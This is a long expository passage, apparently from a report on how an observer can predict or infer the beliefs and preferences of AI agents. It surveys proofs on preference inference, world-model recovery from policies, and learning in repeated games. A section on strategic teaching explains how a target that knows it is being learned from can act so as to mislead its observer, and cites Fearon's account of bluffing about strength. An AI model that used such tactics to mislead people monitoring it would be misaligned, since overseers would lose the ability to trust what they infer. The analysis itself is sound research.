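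In the medical example there is no special context, so both denominators equal 1. With B as d and A as e, the left side is again 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. B's observed advantage of 0.2 is smaller than the 0.6 of patients whose response nobody has seen. If the success rates among patients with controlled blood pressure stayed at 100% for B and 50% for A, the observer could rule out A once such patients made up more than two-thirds of the record.

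If the decision does not affect how often c and z occur, the left side of the formula can be positive only when the target's usual environment already had the value z in more than half of cases. As z becomes rarer, the left side approaches −1, its value when the observer has no record. Theorem 1 can therefore help with an intervention that makes a common condition universal, but not with one that creates a condition the target has hardly ever met.

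Records from other environments can help if the target is grounded in those environments too. Theorem 2 covers records from environments where someone has already fixed some of the variables that the new intervention will fix. In an invented example, a drug will set both heart rate and blood pressure, and 40% of patients at the usual hospital already have both values. At a second hospital, another drug already fixes the heart rate, and 80% of patients have the right blood pressure. At both hospitals, B always works for patients with both values, and A works for half of them. The usual hospital's records give a lower limit of −0.4 on the gap in favour of B. The second hospital's records give a lower limit of 0.8 − (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.2, which is above zero and so rules out A.

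The observer can also combine the worst case for one decision from one environment with the best case for the other decision from another, and keep the combination that gives the highest limit. This limit is always at least as informative as the one from the undisturbed environment alone. Someone must have intervened in the other environments, but an observer that can only watch may still benefit if someone else did so.

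Theorem 3 covers a vaguer change, in which the AI learns that something has altered how its new patients' blood pressure arises, but not what. Bellot and colleagues prove that no record can then rule out any decision, and that the preference gap can take any value from −1 to 1. For instance, the AI might suppose that every patient's blood pressure is now the opposite of what it would have been. No patient in the record was in that position, so the AI could believe that B now always fails and A always works, or the reverse.

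Information about the new patients restores some predictability. In another version of the example, the AI moves to an older population and learns that 90% of these patients have the condition, compared with 40% of its usual patients. The limits for patients who have the condition are then −0.55 and −1. They are looser than the −0.4 and −0.8 for the second drug because the AI knows how common the condition has become but not how it comes about.

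### Weaker assumptions and wider limits

Grounding requires the target to know its usual environment perfectly, which is a strong assumption. Bellot and colleagues therefore also considered an AI whose probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions. They generated random distributions within that range and took the lowest gaps they found, which were −0.55 and −0.88. Such sampling can miss the worst case, and a direct calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9, because an error of 0.1 can remove a tenth of all patients from the group whose results support a treatment.

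The target may also be pursuing something slightly different from the utility the observer sees. Suppose the AI has its own definition of health, which counts a patient as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the official marker shows recovery. The limits then become −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how that definition relates to the marker, both limits fall to −1.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest gap in favour of B | Lowest gap in favour of A |
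|---|---|---|
| Grounded AI, second drug | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| AI's probabilities off by up to 0.1 (sampled) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| AI's own idea of health, 90% agreement | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older patients, 90% with the condition | −0.55 | −1 |
| Unspecified change | −1 | −1 |

These losses look modest in an example that was already unpredictable before anyone weakened the assumptions, but they matter more when the observer can only just rule a decision out. Similarly, if the target chooses imperfectly and notices a difference between two options only when it exceeds some threshold, the smallest gap has to exceed that threshold too.

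Extra knowledge about causes, by contrast, tightens the limits. Suppose the observer knows the AI assumes that patients with naturally controlled blood pressure respond to treatment just as the others would if the drug controlled theirs. B always works for such patients and A works for half of them, so the AI will expect the same of everyone on the drug and choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that a milder assumption, which applies only among patients who are alike in some other recorded respect, also tightens the limits. In either case, the observer has to be right about what the AI assumes, and cannot establish that from the AI's record of decisions.

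The theorems do not assign probabilities to world models, so absurd models count as much as plausible ones. Bellot and colleagues list the absence of probabilities as a possible limitation. Most of the models that fit the medical record would seem silly to a doctor, and an observer with sensible expectations about how AI systems learn could give them little weight. The observer could then forecast the target's choice from the whole collection of models, weighted by probability. But where two models predict identical records, the forecast would depend on the probabilities the observer began with.

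The theorems have other limits. They assume unlimited data, so an observer with a short record needs an extra margin for sampling error. They may also fail when the variables feed back on one another, and they don't account for what the target says about its plans. A target trained never to take certain harmful actions, whatever their expected utility, would not fit the theory either, though it might be easier to predict.

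### Competence as an assumption

In a poster about the work, Bellot and colleagues describe the target's competence as the only assumption their approach needs. This is reasonable if the observer already knows the target is competent and wants to predict what it will do, but an observer trying to find out how capable the target is would be assuming much of the answer.

The inequality in Theorem 1 relies heavily on the assumption that the target is well informed, because its terms describe only what followed from each decision, not which decision the target preferred. The observer uses the outcomes to work out what a well-informed agent could believe, then applies the result to the target. If an incompetent AI and an expert AI left records with the same outcomes for each treatment, the formula would give the same limits for both, but those limits would be valid only for the expert.

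The target's choices can partly test the assumption. An AI that kept prescribing A to its usual patients, for whom B works better, could not be both grounded and trying to maximise recoveries. The observer would not know which of the two was false, because it would again have to separate what the target wants from how well the target pursues it. Prescribing B is weak evidence for the assumption, because an AI that always picks the newer drug might also prescribe B.

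The theorems also require the observer to know the results of every decision, including those a competent agent would avoid. An AI that has settled on B leaves no record of how A performs. Bellot and colleagues assume that the target sometimes tries each option, as it might while exploring early in training, but an observer that arrives later may see only B.

The dispatcher from the start of the report would have the same difficulty. To apply Theorem 1 to a hard coding job, it would have to assume that the program knows how each way of doing a job turns out, but whether the program knows this is a large part of what the dispatcher is trying to find out.

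Even if we assume the target is competent, an observer cannot determine some of its beliefs. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the person would have done equally well had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that no record is enough to establish that a grounded AI believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are close to fair. Judging this kind of fairness requires imagining, the highest of Pearl's levels. An observer can sometimes learn more about the AI's beliefs about harm. In the medical example, the AI might believe that prescribing B instead of A harms nobody, or that it harms as many as two in five patients, but no more.

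### Recovering a world model from a policy

A second group of proofs seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that anyone with access to a sufficiently general agent's policy can recover an accurate world model from it. All three people who wrote the medical example also worked on this paper, so the apparent conflict is not between rival groups of researchers.

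The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It always sees which state it is in. An action taken in one state leads to another with a fixed probability, and the world model is the table of these probabilities. The agent accepts goals such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and it may also receive several goals and need to achieve only one. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps it lists.

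The proof also assumes that the agent is competent, though it need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is the failure rate. If δ is 0.9, for example, the agent must succeed at least a tenth as often.

The procedure for finding one of the probabilities works like a series of bets. Suppose a robot pulls at a sticky drawer that opens on 30% of pulls. An experimenter who does not know this figure lets the robot choose a red or a green button to press before it pulls the drawer 100 times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the drawer opens at most k times, and if it presses green, it succeeds if the drawer opens more than k times.

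Green is the better bet until k reaches 30, and then red is, so a robot that always chooses the better bet will switch from green to red at that point. The experimenter repeats the offer with different values of k, finds the value at which the robot switches, and divides it by 100 to get an estimate of 0.3. Nobody has to watch the robot pull the drawer, because the estimate depends only on which button it chooses.

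If p is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A hundred pulls correspond to a depth of 201, because each pull takes two steps, getting to the drawer and seeing the result, and the button adds one more. The error for the drawer is then at most 0.046 if the robot never chooses badly, and at most 0.145 if its failure rate is 0.9. At that failure rate, a thousand pulls would lower the limit to 0.046. An agent that can pursue long enough goals must therefore have an accurate model of its environment, even if it often fails.

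The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the drawer opened only once in a thousand pulls, the limit on the error after 100 pulls would be about 0.003, or three times the true probability. An agent can apparently be competent in this sense without knowing much about unlikely transitions, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the recovered model to check for rare accidents.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The theorem does not cover these agents, because they failed completely at some goals at every depth tested. The probabilities the procedure recovered were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work, although the experiment used a small artificial world.

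They also proved that the procedure cannot work when an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. An agent that picks the best action would behave the same way whether that action succeeded 90% of the time or 30%, as long as the alternatives were worse, so no method could recover the probabilities from its policy.

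An observer that doubts the target's competence can use a different version of the result, which assumes that the target acts consistently with its own world model, whether or not that model is correct. The same procedure then recovers the target's model, mistakes included, with the same limit on the error. This is closer to what someone predicting the target's behaviour would want. This version still assumes that the target plans reasonably well given its model and tries to achieve the goals it receives.

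### Random choices and hidden states

The proof by Richens and colleagues covers agents that never choose at random and can see everything relevant about their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. When an agent chooses at random, the experimenter looks for the point where its more probable choice changes from green to red. The agent's failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that chose a button by coin toss would do at least half as well as the best agent while revealing nothing.

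The guarantee is looser when the agent sometimes chooses at random. With 100 pulls of the drawer and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.074, compared with 0.048 when the agent never does. Both limits shrink towards zero as the number of pulls grows.

The extension to hidden states is odd because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which seems to imply that an agent can know a world it cannot see. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve one without realising it. After the first choice, the agent in the proof wanders at random until it happens to reach the right place, with no penalty for delay. It needs to know the relevant probability to choose between the two bets, but not where it is. If the goals referred only to what the agent can see, a successful agent might not need to know the underlying world at all.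 The theorem might also be false if delay were penalised.

Cifuentes also found simpler goals that work. The original bets are complicated because a drawer can open 30 times out of 100 in a great many orders. A simpler bet compares the drawer opening once with the drawer staying shut several times in a row. At the true rate of 30%, the drawer is more likely to stay shut three times in a row (34%) than to open once, but less likely to stay shut four times in a row (24%). If a perfect agent prefers to bet on the drawer staying shut three times over one opening, but not four times, the experimenter can conclude that the drawer opens between 28% and 32% of the time.

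### Why the results do not conflict

The recovery procedure depends on the experimenter's freedom to choose the goals. Finding one probability to within a few hundredths took up to a hundred different offers in the original version, and an environment with 20 states and five actions has up to 2,000 such probabilities. Each offer is a test, while someone who can only observe sees just how the target pursued the goals it happened to have.

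The medical AI has one goal and makes one decision about each patient. If it is competent, its choice of B for its usual patients shows that it expects B to do better, but not by how much. It resembles the agents that care only about immediate results, for which Richens and colleagues proved that recovery is impossible. Bellot and colleagues say more about its beliefs by assuming that it knows the true results of each treatment.

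Testing the medical AI on many goals would not necessarily distinguish the model favouring A from the model favouring B either. The recovered table would give the probability of each combination of blood pressure and recovery after each treatment, and the two models agree on all of these probabilities. To tell the models apart, the experimenter would need to include the second drug among the AI's possible actions and set goals that depended on its effects. Richens and colleagues point out more generally that adapting to a changed environment takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent can therefore have a complete and accurate world model in their sense, and an observer can recover all of it, without either knowing what an outside intervention would do.

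An observer that can only watch probably has the best chance with a target that serves many people with different requests. The target's log would contain responses to many goals, and Richens and colleagues suspect that other sets of tasks would reveal a world model as well as those in their proof do. Simple either-or goals like those in Cifuentes's proof might also turn up in ordinary use, when someone asks for whichever of two things is more likely to work. But neither proof shows that everyday requests would cover the transitions an observer cares about. The observer would also need to know what each person had asked for and have some reason to think the target was good at it.

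## Proofs about agents that learn about each other

In the proofs so far, the target behaves the same way whether or not anyone is predicting it, but many targets change their behavior when they are predicted. A poker player who notices that an opponent has started calling every bluff will bluff less often. The opponent's forecast of frequent bluffs then fails because the opponent acted on it.

Game theorists study such cases as repeated games. The players choose their actions at the same time, see what everyone chose, collect a payoff and play again, with no last round. Each player is both an observer and a target. A player's *belief* assigns a probability to each policy the others might be following, and a Bayesian player revises these probabilities after every round. A *best response* is a policy that earns as much as possible given what the others do, or what the player believes they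 will do. The players are in a *Nash equilibrium* if each player's policy is a best response to the policies the others actually follow, so that no player could earn more by changing only its own policy.

### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that Bayesian players can learn to predict each other. Their main condition, called the *grain of truth*, is that each player's belief gives positive probability, however small, to the policy the other actually follows. The players must also know their own payoffs and see every action, but need not know each other's payoffs. Their forecasts of future play then become accurate. Because each player responds as well as it can to those forecasts, play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

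Even a tiny initial probability on the true policy limits how often a player's forecasts can be badly wrong. Suppose a player gives the other's true policy a probability of one in a million. Its forecast is an average over all the policies it considers, weighted by their probabilities, so the probability it gives to the whole record of moves is at least a millionth of the probability under the true policy. Each round in which it gives the actual move half the probability that the true policy does halves the ratio between these two probabilities. Twenty such rounds would bring the ratio below a millionth, so there can be at most 19, unless the player happens to give the actual moves in other rounds a high enough probability to offset this.

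Explaining how players could have such beliefs is harder. Each player's policy is a best response to its belief about the other, so each has to consider policies as sophisticated as its own. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small case in which this is possible. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but in any single round each does better by defecting. Suppose each believes that the other will cooperate until somebody defects or until some unknown date, which may never come, and then defect forever.

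Each player's best response is to cooperate until the other seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect for good. That is a policy of the same kind, so each player's real policy is among those the other considers. But if the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the other's last move, their best responses fall outside the set and their beliefs no longer contain a grain of truth. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of policies that contains its own best responses.

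### Nachbar's objection

Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that the difficulty with tit for tat is typical. In a large class of repeated games, the policies that players anticipate from each other cannot satisfy three conditions at once:

- *Learnability*: if each player follows a policy the other anticipates, both learn to forecast the play.
- *Diversity*: the players do not rule out too much. Roughly, a player who takes one policy seriously also takes simple variations on it seriously, and the two players consider similar ranges of policies.
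- *Consistency*: each player has a best response among the policies the other anticipates.

In Nachbar's example, two players repeatedly choose heads or tails. Each is certain that the other shows heads with the same probability in every round, but does not know what that probability is. These beliefs are learnable, because a player who did behave that way would soon become predictable, and diverse, because they rule out no probability. But a player who wins by matching the other's choice will always show heads when it thinks heads even slightly more likely than tails, and will switch to tails when its estimate drops below one half. So neither player shows heads with a fixed probability, and neither has allowed for the possibility that the other is learning too.

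The general proof uses what Nachbar calls an *evil twin*. For any policy one player might follow, the other player has a policy, the evil twin, that makes the first policy a mistake. If the first player learned to predict the twin, it would see that it should do something else. For example, the evil twin of a fixed sequence of heads and tails is the sequence that beats it every time. A player who thinks the twin is possible, and who could learn to predict it, will not follow the policy that the twin defeats. If the players' beliefs are diverse enough to include all the twins, neither player's best response is a policy that the other anticipates.

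Nachbar's later paper shows that the conflict remains even when players only roughly maximise their payoffs and sometimes act at random, as real agents do. Nachbar's earlier work had left open whether such players could avoid it. Nachbar concludes that beliefs that allow learning must already rule out a good deal, and so must contain some of the equilibrium that the players were supposed to discover.

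Norman (2022) replies that learnability is too strong a requirement, because players only need to be able to forecast optimal play, not every policy they think possible. With this weaker condition, learning is consistent in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, in which players gain by making compatible choices. This makes sense because players in these games have no reason to avoid being predictable, unlike players in a matching game, who lose if they are predictable.

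### Matching pennies for unknown prizes

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a stronger conclusion about such competitive games, and they assume nothing about what the players believe or how they learn. In their example, A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails once a day. A wins if the pennies match, B wins if they differ, and the loser buys the winner a treat.

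| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| A shows heads | B buys A an ice cream | A buys B a Coke |
| A shows tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milkshake |

If the prize were always a dollar and both players cared only about the money, the only equilibrium would be for each to show heads at random half the time. Neither could predict the other's next penny, but each would know the right probabilities, and no forecast could do better than that. When the prizes are treats, neither player knows how much the other likes each one.

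Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days and is due to show tails. A predicts tails and so decides to show tails. But if B is a good predictor too, B foresees this and shows heads, and A's prediction is wrong. As long as both players have definite intentions, at least one must be predicting badly. Both can predict well only if at least one chooses at random and the other knows it.

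A rational player chooses at random only if both options are worth exactly the same to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B values the chips at 1, the Coke at 1.2, buying an ice cream at −1 and buying a milkshake at −1.1. B is then indifferent only if it forecasts that A will show heads with probability 21/43, or about 0.488. B shows heads for certain if its forecast is 0.48, and tails for certain if it is 0.49.

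B's forecast depends only on B's initial beliefs and the record so far. Ten days of play can produce about a million records, so B has at most about a million possible forecasts on day eleven. But B's tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability that they exactly fit one of those forecasts is zero, just as a random point on a line has no chance of landing on one of a million marked points. The same holds on every other day, and for A. So neither player ever chooses at random, and every day at least one of them predicts badly.

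This version of the argument builds on work by the economist James Jordan and assumes the players care only about the current day. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead, and to any learning rule that uses only the observed actions. They start with a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives each action some probability. Before play begins, they add a small random amount to each payoff, once. For almost all the resulting payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning its average squared error in forecasting the other's probabilities does not shrink to zero. Play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium either.

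The proof starts from the assumption that both players predict well for a long stretch. Because their payoffs nearly cancel out, neither can expect to gain much from the other. But if one were almost certain to choose heads, the other would foresee it and profit. Both must therefore choose at random in every round of the stretch, which requires heads and tails to have equal expected payoffs, and such ties almost never occur.

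Better beliefs would not solve the problem. Foster and Young consider players who know how preferences vary and draw every correct inference from the play so far. Such a player has accurate beliefs about the range of possible opponents but is still wrong about almost any particular one. An observer could therefore be perfectly calibrated across many opponents and never learn to predict the one it is facing.

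The theorem depends on exact rationality. Its players choose the better option every time, even if it is better by only a billionth. A player that chose almost at random when two options were almost equally good could choose with stable probabilities, which another player might learn. Real agents, including the language models that researchers have set to play matching games, probably behave more like this. The theorem is therefore better evidence of a conflict between predicting and optimising than of a limit on any existing system.

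### Bystanders and participants

Foster and Young point out that an observer who only watches may still find regularities in the average play. Suppose each player in a game like matching pennies assumes that the other will show heads as often as it has in the past, and plays its best response. The long-run frequencies of heads and tails then settle at their equilibrium values, although the players may keep mispredicting each other. The observer could forecast these frequencies accurately. If it also knew the players' preferences and their learning rule, it could predict nearly every move, because the players would not react to its forecasts.

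Being outside the game doesn't in itself help a bystander predict the next move. If the players already draw every possible inference from the record, a bystander with the same record can't predict better than they do. But a bystander avoids the circularity in the grain of truth problem, because it can consider policies simpler than its own reasoning without having to include itself among them. It loses this advantage if it bets against the players, because they then have a reason to watch it.

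### Reflective oracles

Two programs that try to predict each other by running each other's code may never finish, since each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups holds poison from what his opponent will think that he thinks.

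Leike and colleagues end the regress with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that any program may consult. Given a program, an input and a number p, the oracle determines whether the program will output 1 with a probability above p. The program may itself consult the oracle, even about its own behaviour, which seems to allow a paradox. For example, a program could use the oracle to check whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the other one, so that either definite answer would be false.

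The oracle avoids the contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it answers "1" half the time and "0" half the time, the program also outputs each half the time. The true probability is then exactly one half, so a random answer is allowed.

The policies that a program with access to the oracle could carry out include every policy that an ordinary computer could follow. Leike and colleagues proved that they also include a best response to any belief over the same set of policies, provided a computer can approximate the belief's probabilities from below. To choose between two actions, a player builds a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2, where V₁ and V₂ are the values of the actions on a scale from 0 to 1. The player then asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. If one action is better, the answer identifies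 it. If they are tied, the oracle may answer at random, and either action will do.

A Bayesian player's policy is therefore among the policies the other players already consider, even if they are equally sophisticated. This solves the grain of truth problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, contains the proofs for environments with several agents. Wyeth and colleagues found that the earlier work had not fully stated or proved the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, and supplied the missing proof. If the players know the game and their beliefs cover the whole set of policies, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing almost evenly at random, although Bayesian theory doesn't require them to randomise.

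Wyeth and colleagues explain why this does not contradict Nachbar by splitting the diversity condition into two parts. The first, which their policies satisfy, is that the set stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions. The second, *purity*, requires that for every policy that acts at random, the set contains a deterministic one that always picks an action to which the random policy gives at least some fixed probability.

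The oracle's policies violate purity. In round t, one of them queries the oracle for what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the set is on the list, so this policy differs from each of them in some round, and none can serve as its deterministic stand-in.

Foster and Young's theorem does not apply either, because it requires payoffs that could be any real number in a range, and only countably many games are computable. The oracle also determines the predictions for programs that never give an answer, so it can affect a player's beliefs enough to make the values of two actions exactly equal. The ties that Foster and Young ruled out can therefore occur.

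Leike and colleagues proved that an ordinary computer can approximate a reflective oracle, although no one can build one. The computer keeps a table of answers to the first k questions and runs the programs for k steps to check that the table is consistent. It then tries to extend the table to another question with finer precision. If no extension works, it goes back and changes earlier answers. It can return to each value of k only finitely many times, so every answer eventually stops changing. The oracle is therefore *limit-computable*, meaning that the computer's guesses approach the right answer but no one can tell how close the current guess is.

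That is a weak guarantee for a real system, which could never tell when its forecast of a rival was within 5% of the truth. The search would also be enormous, since there are about 10³⁰ possible tables for ten questions with answers to the nearest thousandth. The result shows that mutual prediction is logically possible for very sophisticated agents, but it gives almost no information about how well two actual programs would predict each other.

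All the players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify, although they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The shared oracle seems to play the role of the built-in equilibrium that Nachbar described, because it settles in advance which of many self-consistent sets of beliefs about each other the players will have. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, on the Alignment Forum, proposes infra-Bayesianism, a theory that lets agents work with partial models, as another possible way round the problem.

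### How a wrong model survives

Even a grain of truth may not be enough if the players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who do not know the rules, or even that there is another player. One repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads, so the player who wants a match wins two rounds in three. Either could win every round by changing its routine. But each believes that any change would very probably bring a payoff of zero forever, so neither tries one and neither learns that this belief is wrong.

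Economists call a stable situation of this kind a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each player's beliefs fit everything it sees, given what it does, but may be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. The dispatcher could end up in one if strong and weak programs do equally well on easy jobs. After watching only easy jobs, it would still think the program equally likely to be strong or weak, and would give it a 33% chance of completing a hard job. If another program completes 40% of hard jobs, the dispatcher will send all of them to that program, and will never find out if the first program is a strong one that would have completed 60%. A dispatcher that cared enough about future jobs would try the first program on a hard job once or twice, but if failures do enough harm it may be rational not to.

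Leike and colleagues get their players out of this trap with Thompson sampling. A player picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the player try actions that it would reject if it weighed all its hypotheses together. These players eventually respond almost as well as possible in any computable game, but they still don't learn how the others would react in situations that never come up.

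Experimenting does not help if the truth is not among the observer's hypotheses. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study players like this, whose beliefs settle on whichever hypothesis comes closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the true probability of each outcome y is Q(y) and a hypothesis gives it probability P(y), the divergence is the sum over all outcomes of

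Q(y) ln(Q(y)/P(y)).

For example, suppose an observer is sure that a program succeeds at either 30% or 80% of jobs, but the true rate is 60%. The divergence is 0.192 for the 30% hypothesis and 0.105 for the 80% one. After 100 jobs with 60 successes, the evidence favours 80% by about 6,200 to one. More data make the observer more confident in a false hypothesis, because the only alternative it considers fits the data even worse.

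In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, each player does what is best given its belief, and its belief includes only the closest hypotheses. A player's actions can affect which hypothesis is closest, because they determine what the player sees. Esponda and Pouzo proved that every game in their framework (with finitely many actions and outcomes) has such an equilibrium, and that if the players' behaviour settles down, it settles into one.

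One of their examples is an instructor who sees a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then sees a second performance. The two performances are independent, so the comment makes no difference. But the instructor believes the second would equal the first, apart from chance and the effect of the comment. Students tend to do better after a bad performance and worse after a good one, so the instructor concludes that criticism helps and praise harms.

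The instructor also loses reputation by criticising a good performance or praising a bad one, in proportion to how far the performance was from average. If the loss is twice that distance, measured on the same scale as the performances, the equations give an equilibrium in which the instructor criticises about 81% of performances, although only half are below average. The instructor regularly tries both praise and criticism, so the mistake does not come from a lack of experimentation. A model that allowed for regression to the mean would correct it.

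### Targets that gain by misleading

So far, no agent has tried to deceive another. But a target that knows an observer is learning from its behaviour can choose that behaviour to influence what the observer learns. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, calls this strategic teaching. In one of his examples, which he relates to two competing firms, the players are Rowena and Colin. Each cell gives Rowena's payoff and then Colin's.

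| | Colin: low output | Colin: medium output |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena: medium output | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Rowena: high output | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Medium output is better for Rowena whatever Colin does. Colin's best reply is also medium, so in the only equilibrium each gets 13. High output gives Rowena 15 if Colin chooses low and 9 if he chooses medium. If it gave her 17 and 14 instead, she would always choose it, and Colin would do best with low output. Colin learns from his own payoffs and Rowena's behaviour but cannot see her payoffs, so she can act as if she had the higher ones. Colin then learns to choose low, which raises Rowena's payoff from 13 to 15 and lowers his from 13 to 7.

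Once Colin has learned that Rowena will choose high output, his forecasts are right every time. He goes wrong only if he infers that high output is what she likes best. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes this gap between predicting behaviour and inferring wants. If he knew that she didn't like high output best, he might keep choosing medium output. That would lower his payoff by 1 in each round and Rowena's by 6, so she would have good reason to give up. Without that knowledge, he can avoid exploitation only by limiting how far he relies on his model of her.

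Schipper proved that the example generalises. Suppose one player follows any learning rule that ignores the other's payoffs and leads to equilibrium whenever both players use it. Across two-player games that have an equilibrium without randomness, the other player can secure on average at least what it would get by committing to an action first and letting the learner respond. This is strictly more than learning in the same way would bring. Teaching brings no such gain in games where both players have the same favourite outcome, or where each can find its best action without knowing what the other wants.

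People seem to teach this way. In an experiment by Duersch, Kolb, Oechssler and Schipper, people played a similar game against a program that always gave the best reply to their last move, and one participant repeated a cycle of four output levels.

Rivals may also mislead each other about what they are capable of. The political scientist James Fearon made this argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War harms both sides, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. But each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and can get a better settlement by exaggerating them. Each therefore has reason to doubt the other's claims, and they may fail to reach a settlement.

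Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The challenger wins a war with probability 80% if it is strong and 40% if it is weak, so a strong challenger expects 70 from war and a weak one 30. If the defender offers 70, it avoids war and keeps 30. If it offers 30, a weak challenger accepts and the defender keeps 70, but a strong one fights and the defender expects 10. The defender should make the lower offer whenever it thinks the challenger has less than a two-thirds chance of being strong. A strong challenger would gladly prove its strength to avoid the lower offer, but a weak one would make the same claims to get the higher one.

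If strong and weak challengers talk and act alike, the defender cannot learn from their conduct how strong they are. Fearon argued that a signal is informative only if sending it has a downside large enough to deter bluffers. A strong state may also prefer to hide its strength, because revealing how it plans to win would help its rival prepare. An observer is less likely to detect hidden strength than a bluff, because a bluff fails once the rival calls it.

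## Experiments with systems trained to model other agents

The players in the proofs start with beliefs about the policies others might follow. The builder of a working observer has to supply those beliefs or a way to learn them. The result is an *opponent model*, which predicts the behavior of another agent, whether rival or partner. Some observers choose from a list of possible policies. Others use a neural network that either condenses the target's record into a short string of numbers, called an *embedding*, or directly predicts the target's next action or destination.

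### A list of possible policies

In type-based modelling, each policy on the observer's list is a *type*. The observer starts with a probability P(θ) for each type θ and revises it by Bayes' rule after seeing a history H:

Pr(θ | H) = P(θ) L(H | θ) / Σ P(θ′) L(H | θ′)

The sum is over all the types on the list. The likelihood L(H | θ) is the product of the probabilities, under type θ, of the actions the target took. The dispatcher used this formula with the types "strong" and "weak" to judge a program from twenty easy jobs.

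A type can be any program that turns a history into probabilities for the next action. Experts can write types by hand, and software can generate them from a description of the task or learn them from old records. Each type gives the observer a forecast for every situation, including those that have never come up. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) extended Kalai and Lehrer's theorem on accurate forecasts to this method. Here, the theorem's "grain of truth" is a positive starting probability for the target's true type.

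An observer can forecast a target's behavior accurately without identifying its type. In one of their examples, the target cooperates for as long as the observer does. Each time the observer defects, the target switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 if it is one type and 0.5 if it is the other. If the target switches after the first defection, an observer that began at even odds now thinks the more easily provoked type is 83% likely. That estimate never changes, because both types behave identically from then on.

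A target that changes type causes a worse failure. Suppose one type always plays A, the other always plays B, and the target switches between them. Once both actions have appeared, the likelihood of each type is zero and the formula gives no answer. Albrecht and colleagues show that adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them fixes this case but causes errors in others. For example, if the target always plays A, and the types are "always A" and "A or B at random", the observer settles on a probability of two-thirds for the correct type, however long it watches.

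Many policies have adjustable parameters, and the list of types can also grow too long to handle if the observer keeps a separate type for every setting. In *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, Albrecht and Stone instead keep one estimate of the parameters for each type and update it as the target acts.

### Testing whether the model is right

Bayes' rule only compares the types with one another, so an observer can become almost certain of one even when all of them are wrong. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, devised a way to test a single hypothesis without comparing it with alternatives.

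A target with three possible actions illustrates the problem. In the table, the score is the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the action taken, divided by the highest probability it assigned to any action.

| Round | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2, 3 | Action taken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
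| 4 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The average score is 0.47. A target that followed the hypothesis would average 0.81, and would score 0.47 or less only about one time in 300, so even five actions are fairly strong evidence against this hypothesis.

For long records and several kinds of score, the test uses simulation. At every step it draws an action from the hypothesis, which builds up an imaginary record â alongside the real record a. After t steps the test statistic is

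T = (1/t) Σ_τ Σ_k w_k [z_k(a^τ) − z_k(â^τ)].

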